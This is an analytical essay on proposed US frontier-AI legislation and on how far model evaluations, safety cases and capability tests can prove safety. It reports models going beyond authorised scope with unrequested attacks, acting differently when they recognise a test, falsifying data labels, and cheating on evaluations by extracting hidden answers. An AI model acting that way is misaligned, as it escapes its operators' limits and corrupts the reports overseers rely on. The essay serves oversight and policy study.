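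The FRONTIER Act also relies mainly on regular reviews of the company. By the time it deploys a new frontier model, a developer would have to publish a report that includes any catastrophic-risk assessments it made under its own framework, and their results. This is close to California's existing rule. Only "very large" developers would need a licensed verifier. These are companies that, over the previous three years, earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. A company that had spent $9 billion would not need a verifier, but would still need a yearly audit of whether it followed its own framework.

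The verifier would report at least every six months to the developer and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. A developer could release a model the day after one report, when the next might not be due for nearly six months. The bill partly closes this gap. A verifier that concluded that new capabilities had undermined an earlier favourable finding would have seven days to report this, and the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time. The government could also revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified fell below the required standard, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had failed to act on its advice.

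Under that standard, a model passes if its anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, with each weighted by probability and size. Suppose a verifier expects a model to produce benefits worth $20 billion and estimates a 1-in-1,000 chance that it will contribute to a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion, so the model passes. If the chance is 1 in 20, the expected harm is $50 billion and the model fails. The result depends on a probability that nobody can measure well. The standard could also allow a very popular model to carry more risk than one with few users, because its benefits would be larger.

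### The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could first issue a provisional order, normally after giving the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem. If the danger left no time for that, the Secretary could act at once.

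"Imminent" may be less demanding than it sounds. The U.S. House of Representatives bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of serious harm. Read literally, this covers a model that creates such a risk today, even if any attack is years away. A developer would reply that this reading makes "imminent" almost meaningless, and a court might agree.

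But the developer might have to wait before making that argument in court. It would have ten days to ask for a hearing at the Commerce Department, where the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. The Secretary would then have 30 days to decide. A provisional order would last at most 45 days, and until a final order replaced it, courts could hear only constitutional challenges to the law itself. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it. The federal district court in Washington could set aside a final order that was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Violators would face civil penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison.

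Section 8 would also be the only legal way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This might prevent another sudden export-control directive like the one against Claude Fable 5, but officials could say they were acting on another ground, such as ordinary national security.

### Where the bills stand in December 2026

None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. Any that Congress hasn't passed by the end of its current term on 3 January 2027 will expire, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

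The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in July. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte, a sponsor of the bill, hoped in September for a hearing in November and thought Congress could vote on a combined AI package in December. On 1 December, Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, reported that Trahan, another sponsor, was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't accepted the changes.

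Part of the disagreement is about state law. The original bill would prevent states from imposing new risk transparency, outside audit and incident reporting duties on AI developers. Trahan published an outline on 19 November that would let stronger state laws stand, but as of 29 November she hadn't released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Her version would also require disclosure and audits when a company uses AI to help build new models with little human involvement.

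Khan warns that Congress could override state laws before the federal replacement works. The original FRONTIER Act would have this problem because it delays its federal requirements but not its override of state law. Large developers would have up to a year to publish a federal safety framework. Verification would take longer, since the government would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have a year to hire a verifier after the first suitable one got its licence.

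The American AI Security Act is before the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees. Ted Lieu, a Democrat who will join the House leadership in January, sponsors a separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. He is also drafting a bill on testing and audits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

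Pramila Jayapal, another Democrat, would go much further. Her plan, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), would require AI companies to have a public charter to operate. High-risk systems would have to be shown to be safe in isolated government facilities before release. She has published an outline but hasn't introduced a bill.

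Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects the new Democratic majorities to push for rules on frontier models, but considers their scope and timing uncertain because a Republican remains president. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Democrats will have at least 259 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats, so if everyone voted, they would need up to 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

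### Two cases

Suppose a developer hands its model to an evaluator and plans to release it 31 days later. On day 25, the evaluator might find that the model can break into well-defended networks with little human help. Or it might have found nothing alarming by day 30 but still have important tests to run. The table shows what would happen in each situation under each design. OpenAI leaves the length of CAISI's evaluation to Congress, so the table assumes 30 days.

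| Design | Serious cyber capability found on day 25 | Evaluation unfinished on day 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI recommends fixes. The developer may release the model without them, but must publish the findings and its response. | The developer may release the model without penalty. |
| Anthropic's framework | If the evaluator finds a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards, the agency may seek a fine or hold back further models. | There is no 30-day limit. If a required evaluation is missing or the evaluator had too little time, the agency may hold back further models. |
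| Hassabis's body, voluntary stage | The developer may release the model. | The developer may release the model. |
| Hassabis's body, mandatory stage | The model stays off the US market if the finding means that it fails. | The model presumably stays off the market until it passes. |
| FRONTIER Act | A verifier that sees an imminent catastrophic risk must alert the Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary may suspend the release. Otherwise the developer may go ahead. | There is no review deadline before release. The developer may go ahead once it publishes its own report. |
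| American AI Security Act | The developer generally has to carry out the NSA's recommendations first. | The review may run to day 60 if the NSA gets an extension. If it is still unfinished, the developer may release the model. |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | A developer that is taking part in the programme may release the model. | The developer may release the model, unless the Energy Department decides that taking part includes waiting for the results. |

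If the evaluator finds the cyber capability, only Hassabis's mandatory stage and the American AI Security Act would normally hold the model back. The FRONTIER Act could do so too, but only if the Secretary decided that releasing the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. Good safeguards might reduce that risk enough to make an order hard to justify.

The FRONTIER Act has the lightest routine check of the three bills, but it could stop a model for months. Suppose the verifier alerts the Secretary on day 28 and the Secretary issues a provisional order the same day. That order could last until day 73. If the Secretary then made it final, the suspension would run to day 163 before it needed renewal.

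If the evaluator runs late, most of the proposals let the developer release the model anyway. Under Anthropic's framework, however, a rushed or missing evaluation can count against the developer, which gives companies a reason to hand over their models early and answer the evaluator's questions quickly. It also seems to make a careful developer responsible for delays it didn't cause, such as an evaluator losing half its staff. Lawmakers would probably want an exception for such delays.

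The two situations would often occur together. An evaluator that finds a dangerous capability on day 25 has good reason to run more tests, for example to see whether an ordinary criminal could use the capability and whether the safeguards would stop him. The remaining five days may not be enough. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would then have to report what it knew by day 30 or let the developer release the model before the tests were finished.

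### The argument over deemed clearance

OpenAI's blueprint and the American AI Security Act both include deemed clearance, which protects developers from officials who block a product by doing nothing. An agency that refuses permission usually has to give reasons, which the company can challenge in court. A company still waiting for a decision has much less to challenge, though it may lose just as many customers.

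Officials could also use delay as censorship, holding back a chatbot because they disliked its political answers. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the US Supreme Court ruled against a film-censorship law partly because the law did not guarantee a prompt decision by the courts. Courts haven't settled whether releasing an AI model counts as speech. If it does, a review with a firm deadline would be easier to defend than one that could go on indefinitely. Even Khan, who criticises OpenAI's default, accepts that avoiding a single government censor is a legitimate aim.

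She objects that the rule would bind least when CAISI was most overloaded. An evaluator is likely to fall behind when several companies launch models at once, or when a model is so unfamiliar that the usual tests don't work. Models would then reach the public unexamined when the government understood them least. Developers might also learn to submit models during busy periods or to answer questions slowly, if the deadline kept running.

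American chemical law had a similar default from 1976 to 2016, and drug law had one before that. Under a 1938 statute, a company could generally start selling a new drug if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) didn't object within 60 days. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. She doubted the safety data and repeatedly told the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period. By the time the company withdrew the application, doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. In 1962 Congress replaced the default with a requirement for explicit approval.

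Kelsey succeeded because she was unusually stubborn and the law let her pause the review period. An AI law could similarly start the review period only once the developer had supplied working access and complete information. Developers then couldn't use up the review period by delaying, but the rule wouldn't help an evaluator with too few staff.

Khan suggests either funding CAISI to match its workload or replacing automatic clearance with a time-limited extension. Suppose CAISI can finish two evaluations every 30 days, and five companies submit models on the same day. The rules would then have different results:

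- With automatic clearance after 30 days, CAISI finishes two evaluations and three models go out without one.
- With a single 30-day extension, it finishes four and one model goes out without an evaluation.
- With no automatic clearance, it finishes all five, but one model waits about 90 days even if it is harmless.

The extension works well here because the rush is temporary. It gives CAISI time to clear a backlog but doesn't increase the number of models it can test. If five new models arrived every month, CAISI could still evaluate only two, and most would eventually be released without a completed review. Khan notes that an earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan implied funding of about $100 million a year for CAISI. At that level, she expects the main constraints to be scarce experts and secure computing facilities, more than the cost of running the models.

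The American AI Security Act already contains such an extension, so OpenAI's plan and the bill differ less on the default than on the NSA's power to insist on changes. Lawmakers could improve the extension by requiring the agency to publish its reasons for using it and to give priority to models with worrying early results. They could also allow a limited release to vetted customers during the extra time, which would ease the burden of the delay without giving everyone access to a model the government had only partly tested.

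### What the drug and aircraft comparisons assume

Supporters of an approval rule often point to medicines and aircraft. Such a rule makes the company responsible for producing good evidence. If the tests are inconclusive, the product stays off the market, so the company has a strong reason to run better tests. Under most of the proposals above, however, a developer can still release its model after inconclusive tests.

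*Certified Safe* sketches such a system for the largest AI projects. A company would need approval before it begins a large training run and again before it deploys the finished model, and monitoring would continue after release. The paper identifies several obstacles, including how to decide what a model must show before deployment, how to run reliable experiments on it, and how to let clearly safe models avoid the full process. If those models had to go through the full process, the regulator would spend much of its time on harmless products.

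*An FDA for AI?* (2024), by Carson Ezell and Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, examines where the comparison with drug approval fits poorly. One difficulty is defining what the regulator would approve. A drug company submits a particular molecule at a particular dose for a particular disease, and the molecule stays the same after approval. An AI developer might submit a model's weights, but the model's abilities also depend on the tools, instructions and safeguards around it. Other companies may also build the model into their own products, which makes responsibility harder to assign.

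Carpenter and Ezell also stress that regulators know much less about how AI could cause harm than about how drugs could. A drug trial can miss a rare side effect, but researchers know to watch the patients. Harm from an AI model may reach people who never used it, such as the victims of a cyberattack. The FDA's way of weighing benefits against risks therefore suits AI less well. A cancer patient may reasonably accept a dangerous drug because the patient also stands to gain from it. The FRONTIER Act would apply similar reasoning to a model whose users get the benefits while strangers bear much of the risk.

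Deadlines can still cause problems when a rule requires a regulator's approval before release. The FDA has target dates for its drug decisions, but a drug stays off the market until the agency approves it, even if the date passes. Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before those dates later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data. If the finding is right, a regulator under time pressure may approve products it would otherwise have questioned, even when the law lets it wait.

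The agency in Anthropic's proposal would step in only after finding a violation, so Khan's description of the proposal as an aviation-style testing regime fits only loosely. Hassabis's mandatory stage is closer to the aviation rule.

Aircraft certification also depends on a mature science of how aircraft fail. Engineers can calculate the load that should break a wing and then bend a real one until it breaks. Even so, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relies heavily on the manufacturer, whose own employees carry out much of the certification work on its behalf. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A congressional investigation found that Boeing had withheld important information about the flight-control software involved. The FAA had full power to refuse the design, but it didn't know enough about the software to use that power. Congress tightened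 the certification rules in 2020.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility that approval could work for AI. They think governments could first learn from lighter rules and improve their tests, which is roughly the sequence Hassabis proposes.

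## Why a fixed list of tests does not cover a general-purpose model

A company that wants to register a solvent can look up in advance, in REACH's annexes, which studies it has to supply. No comparable list exists for frontier models. One may come as the field matures, but it would cover much less of what matters than the annexes do for a chemical, because a general-purpose model has no fixed set of uses and, as Carpenter and Ezell point out, its abilities vary with the tools and instructions it is given.

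### Identity, endpoints and dose

The solvent is the same molecule in every drum. Toxicologists know of a limited number of ways a chemical can injure the body, and a study can measure each one. They can also estimate the effects of doses they haven't tested. If rats show no harm at 60 milligrams per kilogram and clear harm at 200, a toxicologist can make a reasonable guess about 100.

A developer can identify a model's weights just as exactly, but the same weights could answer homework questions in one product and operate a computer for two days with hacking tools in another. Suppose a regulator chose 10 kinds of harm, 20 sets of tools and 20 styles of instruction. Testing each of the 4,000 combinations 100 times would take 400,000 runs. At $168 a run, the median cost for one recent model on a difficult hacking test described below, this would cost about $67 million. A large developer could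 afford that, but the results would cover only the harms, tools and instructions the regulator had thought of.

Models have no good equivalent of a dose either. Evaluators can vary how much computing a model may use on a task, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has shown that raising this limit changes the capability they measure, but instructions can't be placed on a scale in the same way. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to a set of arithmetic problems, and an OpenAI model's accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. The model was already on sale, and repeating the plain questions would not have revealed the difference.

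### What testers found after release

In July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, which operates a web browser and other software for its user. CAISI had early access to it and later attacked the released product. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI's experts found two security flaws that they at first thought were useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way. They then combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the AI, and the attack worked about half the time. This was a weakness in the product rather than a new ability of the model, but someone who tested the software and the model separately could easily have passed both.

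GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a more recent case. On 1 December AISI reported that the model had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. It succeeded in every run it completed, and the median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts.

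The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. The models ran without their usual safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. OpenAI had placed Astra in its highest category of cyber risk at launch, so the danger was already recognized, but how much the model could do was a surprise. Even so, customers had been using Astra for almost three months when AISI published the result.

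### Two tests of the same behaviour

Before Astra's release, AISI tested whether it would stay within the limits of a cybersecurity exercise. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on outside software, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs. GPT-5.5 never did, but AISI gave it a smaller set of tests, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*.

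The exercise was a simulation with no connection to real systems. OpenAI's cyber classifiers, filters designed to block this kind of activity, were off. The main limitation, according to AISI, is that Astra may have noticed signs of the simulation and behaved differently as a result. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how often customers would see such an attack, but they suggest that Astra was more prone to this behaviour than Sol in the situation AISI set up.

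In OpenAI's own tests, by contrast, Astra misbehaved less than Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes the company as saying that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks, in which an automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol.

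OpenAI and AISI both tested whether the models stayed within their authorised scope, and they ranked the models in opposite order. Two laboratories that disagreed like this about which of two solvents irritates the skin more would suspect a mistake, but both of these rankings could be right because the tests put the models in different situations. One of OpenAI's tests planted an off-limits server inside the exercise. In AISI's test, internet access appeared to have been left on by accident, and earlier attempts at the task had failed.

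Small changes to the instructions also changed the results. The system card gives AISI's earlier figures for Astra, which attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when its instructions didn't mention whether the internet was off limits. When AISI made the limits more explicit, this fell to 2 of 500 (0.4%). Real customers write both kinds of instruction, so a regulator that wanted a single number for "stays in scope" would have to decide which kind to test, and that choice could change the same model's measured attack rate by a factor of 30.

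AISI based the Astra test on recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source software projects. In 10 of 122 runs of an earlier AISI exercise with several models, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the live internet. A list of required tests drawn up a year before the Astra test would probably not have included anything like it. AISI says that evaluators also need to spot failures that no previous model has shown, and that how to do this is an open question.

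### Few tests have been checked

Before regulators accept a new toxicity test, laboratories normally try it on substances whose effects they already know, to see whether it gives the right answers and whether different laboratories get the same results. The OECD guidelines for testing chemicals are based on this kind of work. AI evaluators know the true abilities of few models independently of the tests, so they have much less to check a new test against.

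Even a popular test of an ordinary skill can be badly flawed. SWE-bench Verified gives a model 500 real programming problems and runs automatic checks on the code it writes. Human developers screened the problems in 2024. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had flawed checks that rejected correct solutions, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

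That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set of 500. OpenAI had picked problems that looked suspicious, so the share across the whole set is probably lower than in the ones it picked. In a test for a dangerous skill, a check that rejects correct answers would make a model look safer than it is.

OpenAI reports similar trouble with the tests it used on Astra:

- Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, perhaps partly because it remembered some of the flaws from its training.
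- In a biology test, some interim versions of the model worked out how many answers were correct from the name of a variable in the test software.
- The public grading program for another cyber test couldn't reliably tell whether a model had found the intended flaw, so OpenAI added its own check.
- OpenAI retired two older cyber tests because recent models had reached the top of the scale.

Pass marks are uncertain as well. OpenAI says it found thresholds for three new biology tests difficult to set and relied partly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. The thresholds may be reasonable guesses, but they rest on much less evidence than a no-effect dose from an animal study.

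OpenAI could drop or repair a bad test as soon as it found the problem. If a statute had named the test, developers might have had to keep reporting a score they knew was misleading until lawmakers changed the text. A regulator could avoid this by listing the tests in guidance that it can revise quickly, but developers would then have less notice of what they have to supply.

### Narrowing the question to catastrophes

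People usually reply that a release condition doesn't have to cover everything a model can do. A government could ask only whether the model creates a serious risk of catastrophe, and list the catastrophes it has in mind, so wrong tax advice wouldn't count. The EU's Code of Practice, Anthropic's framework and Hassabis's proposal for a standards body all narrow the question this way, but their lists differ.

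| Risk | EU Code | Anthropic | Hassabis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons | Yes | No | Not named among the tests |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | In part, through tests for deception and attempts to bypass safeguards |
| Automated research and development | As a possible source of other risks | Yes, where it could worsen the other listed risks | Not named among the tests |
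| Large-scale manipulation | Yes | No | No |
| Anything else | The company must look for further risks | The list may need adjusting over time | "Other high-risk domains" |

Anthropic says it chose risks whose harm would be severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term. Its list leaves out manipulation, so a developer wouldn't have to assess whether its model could run a campaign of personalised lies before an election. It also leaves out chemical weapons, which is harder to explain, since a chemical attack could kill many people and a model might help someone plan one.

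The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the relevant part of the Code, has the broadest list. It lists automated AI research as a source of risk for companies to consider, though not as a risk in its own right. When companies look for further risks, they must also consider subjects like mental health, discrimination and concentration of power. They decide for themselves whether their model poses such a systemic risk, so a company could consider its chatbot's effect on lonely teenagers and conclude that the Code doesn't require it to do anything more.

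Hassabis mentions nuclear threats and self-improving systems as dangers that may be coming, but doesn't name them among the tests. The standards body he proposes would decide what the "other high-risk domains" are. This makes his list the easiest to extend, but developers reading the proposal today couldn't tell what they would have to test.

Proposed revision schedules also vary widely. Hassabis suggests updating the evaluations perhaps every three months at first. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, with emergency updates only in rare cases. Anthropic gives no timetable for revising its list of risks.

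A short list of catastrophes reduces the work of evaluation, but each entry names a kind of harm without specifying how to test for it. "Loss of control" was on the Code's list more than a year before AISI reported its results on Astra, but the list didn't include a test of what a model does when internet access seems to have been left on by accident. AISI got that idea from real incidents.

Narrowing works better for cyberattacks than for loss of control. In Zero Energy, AISI gave the models a goal and let them choose how to reach it, so it could check whether they had succeeded even when they did something unexpected. Loss of control has no such endpoint to check for, and an evaluator who sees no misbehaviour may have put the model in the wrong situation. The Code makes some allowance for this by requiring open-ended testing, in which evaluators look for unexpected behaviour as well as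 running set tasks.

### Requiring a safety case instead

A regulator could also require a safety case instead of prescribing tests, as British regulators have long done in industries such as offshore oil. The developer would choose the tests but would have to explain why they were enough.

Suppose a company wants to sell access to a model that is good at finding security flaws. The company's main claim is that selling access through its own servers for the next six months won't make serious cyberattacks materially more likely. To support this, it argues that criminals will rarely get useful help from the model. As evidence, it reports that skilled testers tried to get past its filter 2,000 times and succeeded 10 times (0.5%).

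A filter that blocks 99.5% of attempts at misuse might pass a list of required tests. In a safety case, the company has to show how that figure supports its safety claim, and a reviewer can ask how often a criminal would try. Someone who made 200 attempts would succeed once on average. The company might answer that it closes an account after five blocked attempts, so a criminal would need about 40 accounts (200 ÷ 5). It might add that it checks customers' identities, which makes 40 accounts hard to get.

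The claim now depends heavily on the identity checks, which the filter test didn't examine. It also assumes that criminals don't learn from each other. If one of them shares a method that works, the next needs only one attempt. The company should test its identity checks and watch for shared methods. It should also say when the safety case would no longer hold, for example if someone steals the weights or the company connects the model to new tools.

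In a safety case for Astra, OpenAI would have had to address the conflicting results on whether the model stays in scope. It could have argued that its own tests better reflected how customers would use the model, or that its safeguards would stop the behaviour AISI had seen. Either argument would have given a regulator a specific claim to challenge. With a list of tests, both results could have been recorded without anyone having to reconcile them.

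AISI has done much of the work of adapting safety cases to AI. In November 2024 it published a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous cyber abilities, and in May 2025 it published an example safety case for safeguards against misuse. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 provides for safety case reviews before the company launches models that reach certain capability levels. The EU Code requires a Model Report that is close to a safety case.

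In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Stephen Barrett and colleagues tried to work out how much confidence a safety case about cyber misuse deserved. The attempt helped them improve the argument, but they found it hard to express their confidence as a number. That difficulty complicates a release condition, because an authority must eventually decide whether the argument is strong enough.

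A more basic worry is that the company already knows what conclusion it wants. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. An official review in 2009 found that the people responsible for the aircraft's safety case had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe, because it had flown for decades, and had missed serious fire hazards. AI developers don't have decades of safe operation to mislead them, but pressure from launch dates and competitors could lead them to make the same assumption.

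Safety cases suit general-purpose models better than a fixed list does, but reviewing them takes much more skilled officials. A clerk can see that a required test is missing, while judging whether a set of tests supports a claim takes roughly the expertise of the people who wrote the safety case, and two good reviewers may disagree. A safety case also can't address a danger that neither the company nor the reviewer has thought of.

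A law could require both a few fixed tests and a safety case. The tests would stop a developer from arguing that it didn't need to test at all, and would give officials some results to compare across companies. The developer would then have to explain in its safety case what those tests could have missed.

### Chemicals that don't fit the list either

Chemical regulators have some of the same problems. Companies register some petroleum and plant products whose composition is partly unknown or varies from batch to batch. A substance can also behave differently when it consists of extremely small particles. The EU had to amend REACH's annexes to require specific information about these nanoforms, effective January 2020.

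REACH mostly assesses substances one at a time, while people encounter many at once. The 20,000 registered substances form about 200 million possible pairs, so nobody will ever test them all. Polymers are exempt from registration until the authorities find a practical way to identify the ones that need it.

Chemical law has also missed effects for which no standard test existed. By the early 1990s scientists were warning that some chemicals interfere with hormones. The OECD did not adopt its first guideline for an animal test designed to detect such effects until 2007, and the EU added hormone disruption to its hazard classes in 2023. But once laboratories had the tests, they could use them on thousands of substances already on sale. OpenAI, by contrast, retired several evaluations in a single model's system card.

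## How much a passed test proves

A model passes a test for a dangerous ability if evaluators don't see the ability. The model may lack it, or the evaluators may not have found the tools and instructions that would bring it out. The model may also have behaved differently because it recognised the test. A failed test is easier to interpret, because a model that breaks into a test network even once has shown that it can, barring a fault in the test. A capability test therefore gives a lower bound on what a model can do, but a release condition requires an upper bound.

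Toxicologists also get misleading passes, for example when a study uses too few animals or too low a dose. But an AI model may behave differently because it is being tested, which a solvent can't do.

### Sixty failures in a row

An evaluator asks a model to write a working attack on a particular program, and the model fails all 60 attempts. If its true success rate were p, the chance of 60 failures would be (1 − p)^60, which falls to 5% when p is about 4.9%. The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 5%. For n independent failures, the upper bound is roughly 3/n, so a bound of 1% requires 300 failures and a bound of 0.1% requires 3,000. At $168 a run, the cost given earlier for a difficult hacking test, 3,000 runs would cost about $500,000 for a single task.

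Many evaluators make far fewer attempts. In the AISI study *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran each model five times per task in each set-up. Five runs per task is reasonable for estimating an average over many tasks, but five failures on one task are compatible with a success rate of up to 45%.

Even a low success rate may be enough for an attacker. Someone who can make 60 attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, and a hacker can usually tell which attempt worked. The same rate is less useful to someone making a biological weapon, who might need weeks in a laboratory to find out that an answer was wrong.

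The 3/n rule also assumes that the attempts are independent. If a broken tool caused all 60 failures, the evaluator has learned about as much as from a single failure. And the bound applies only to the instructions and tools that the evaluator used. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra includes an example from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified no data labels in 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause. Those runs alone would support an upper bound of 0.015%. Without the explanation, Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%, which is 11 times the bound.

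### A screening calculation

Doctors use a standard calculation to work out what a negative test result means for a patient, and the same calculation works for models. In this invented example, 20 of 1,000 models (2%) are dangerous, and the test wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. The two columns differ only in the share of dangerous models that the test catches.

| | Test catches 80% | Test catches 40% |
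| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous models that pass | 4 | 12 |
| Safe models that pass | 882 | 882 |
| Chance that a model that passed is dangerous | 4 ÷ 886 = 0.45% | 12 ÷ 894 = 1.3% |
| Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | 16 ÷ 114 = 14% | 8 ÷ 106 = 7.5% |

A pass cuts the probability of danger from 2% to 0.45% with the better test, but only to 1.3% with the weaker one. An official who sees a pass can't tell from the result alone which figure applies.

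Evaluators can rarely estimate how often a test finds a skill that a model has, because they know the true abilities of so few models. They can train a model to hide a skill and see whether their test finds it, but a deliberately hidden skill may be easier or harder to find than one that nobody has noticed.

How much a pass proves also depends on how common dangerous models are. If 20% of new models were dangerous instead of 2%, a model that passed the better test would have a 5.3% chance of being dangerous, and one that passed the weaker test would have a 14% chance. Regulators should therefore be less reassured by the same pass as models become more capable.

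### How much more effort brings out

Evaluators can find more of a model's capabilities by giving it better tools, more attempts or more computation. McFadyen and colleagues measured the effect of computation on up to 12 models, counting computation in tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes. They compared the token budgets evaluators typically use with larger ones.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
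| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gains varied widely between models. The gains in programming were small partly because the budgets were already large. The HealthBench result is more surprising, because a budget about 600 times larger made almost no difference.

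The study's cyber results matter most for a release condition. On 71 hacking exercises, the scores of all ten models were still rising when the evaluators stopped at 50 million tokens per attempt, so the study did not establish how well the models would do with more. With large budgets, newer models generally scored higher and solved harder tasks. A test with a fixed budget can therefore understate the abilities of each new generation by more than it did those of the last.

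Feedback also helped. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised models' scores by 25.2 points when the evaluators told the models whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when they didn't. Hackers often get this kind of feedback without an evaluator, since they can see whether a stolen password works.

Other recent studies suggest limits to what extra computing can achieve. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that larger budgets raised success on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, but made no meaningful difference on a test of investigating attacks. In that test, the models often spent the extra money on more searches after missing the key evidence. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied AI agents that train other models. On an easy mathematics benchmark, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget. On harder tasks, the agents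 kept refining their first strategy when they needed a different one.

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measured four agent systems at budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. All four kept improving, but at large budgets they gained less from continuing one long session than from starting several independent ones. An evaluator who lets a model work on one attempt for days may therefore miss something that a dozen fresh attempts would have revealed.

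A model's test score can depend more on the tools and instructions testers give it than on which model it is. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites 2024 work by the non-profit METR, which found that on certain tasks this kind of elicitation made a much larger difference than the model version. A company could therefore get a lower score for a stronger model by testing it less thoroughly.

A model may have no hidden dangerous ability for more computing to reveal. If its score stops rising as the computing budget grows, that is some evidence of a real limit, though a different method might still get past it. If the score is still rising when the test ends, the evaluators haven't found the limit.

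### Three measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how uncertain a test result can be even when experienced evaluators run the test. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day. METR then estimates the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

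Sol often cheated in tests run by METR (2026), which detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to work out what the hidden checks tested. METR's estimate for Sol depends on how METR scores these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
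| --- | --- | --- |
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

All three methods have a problem. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved the task honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

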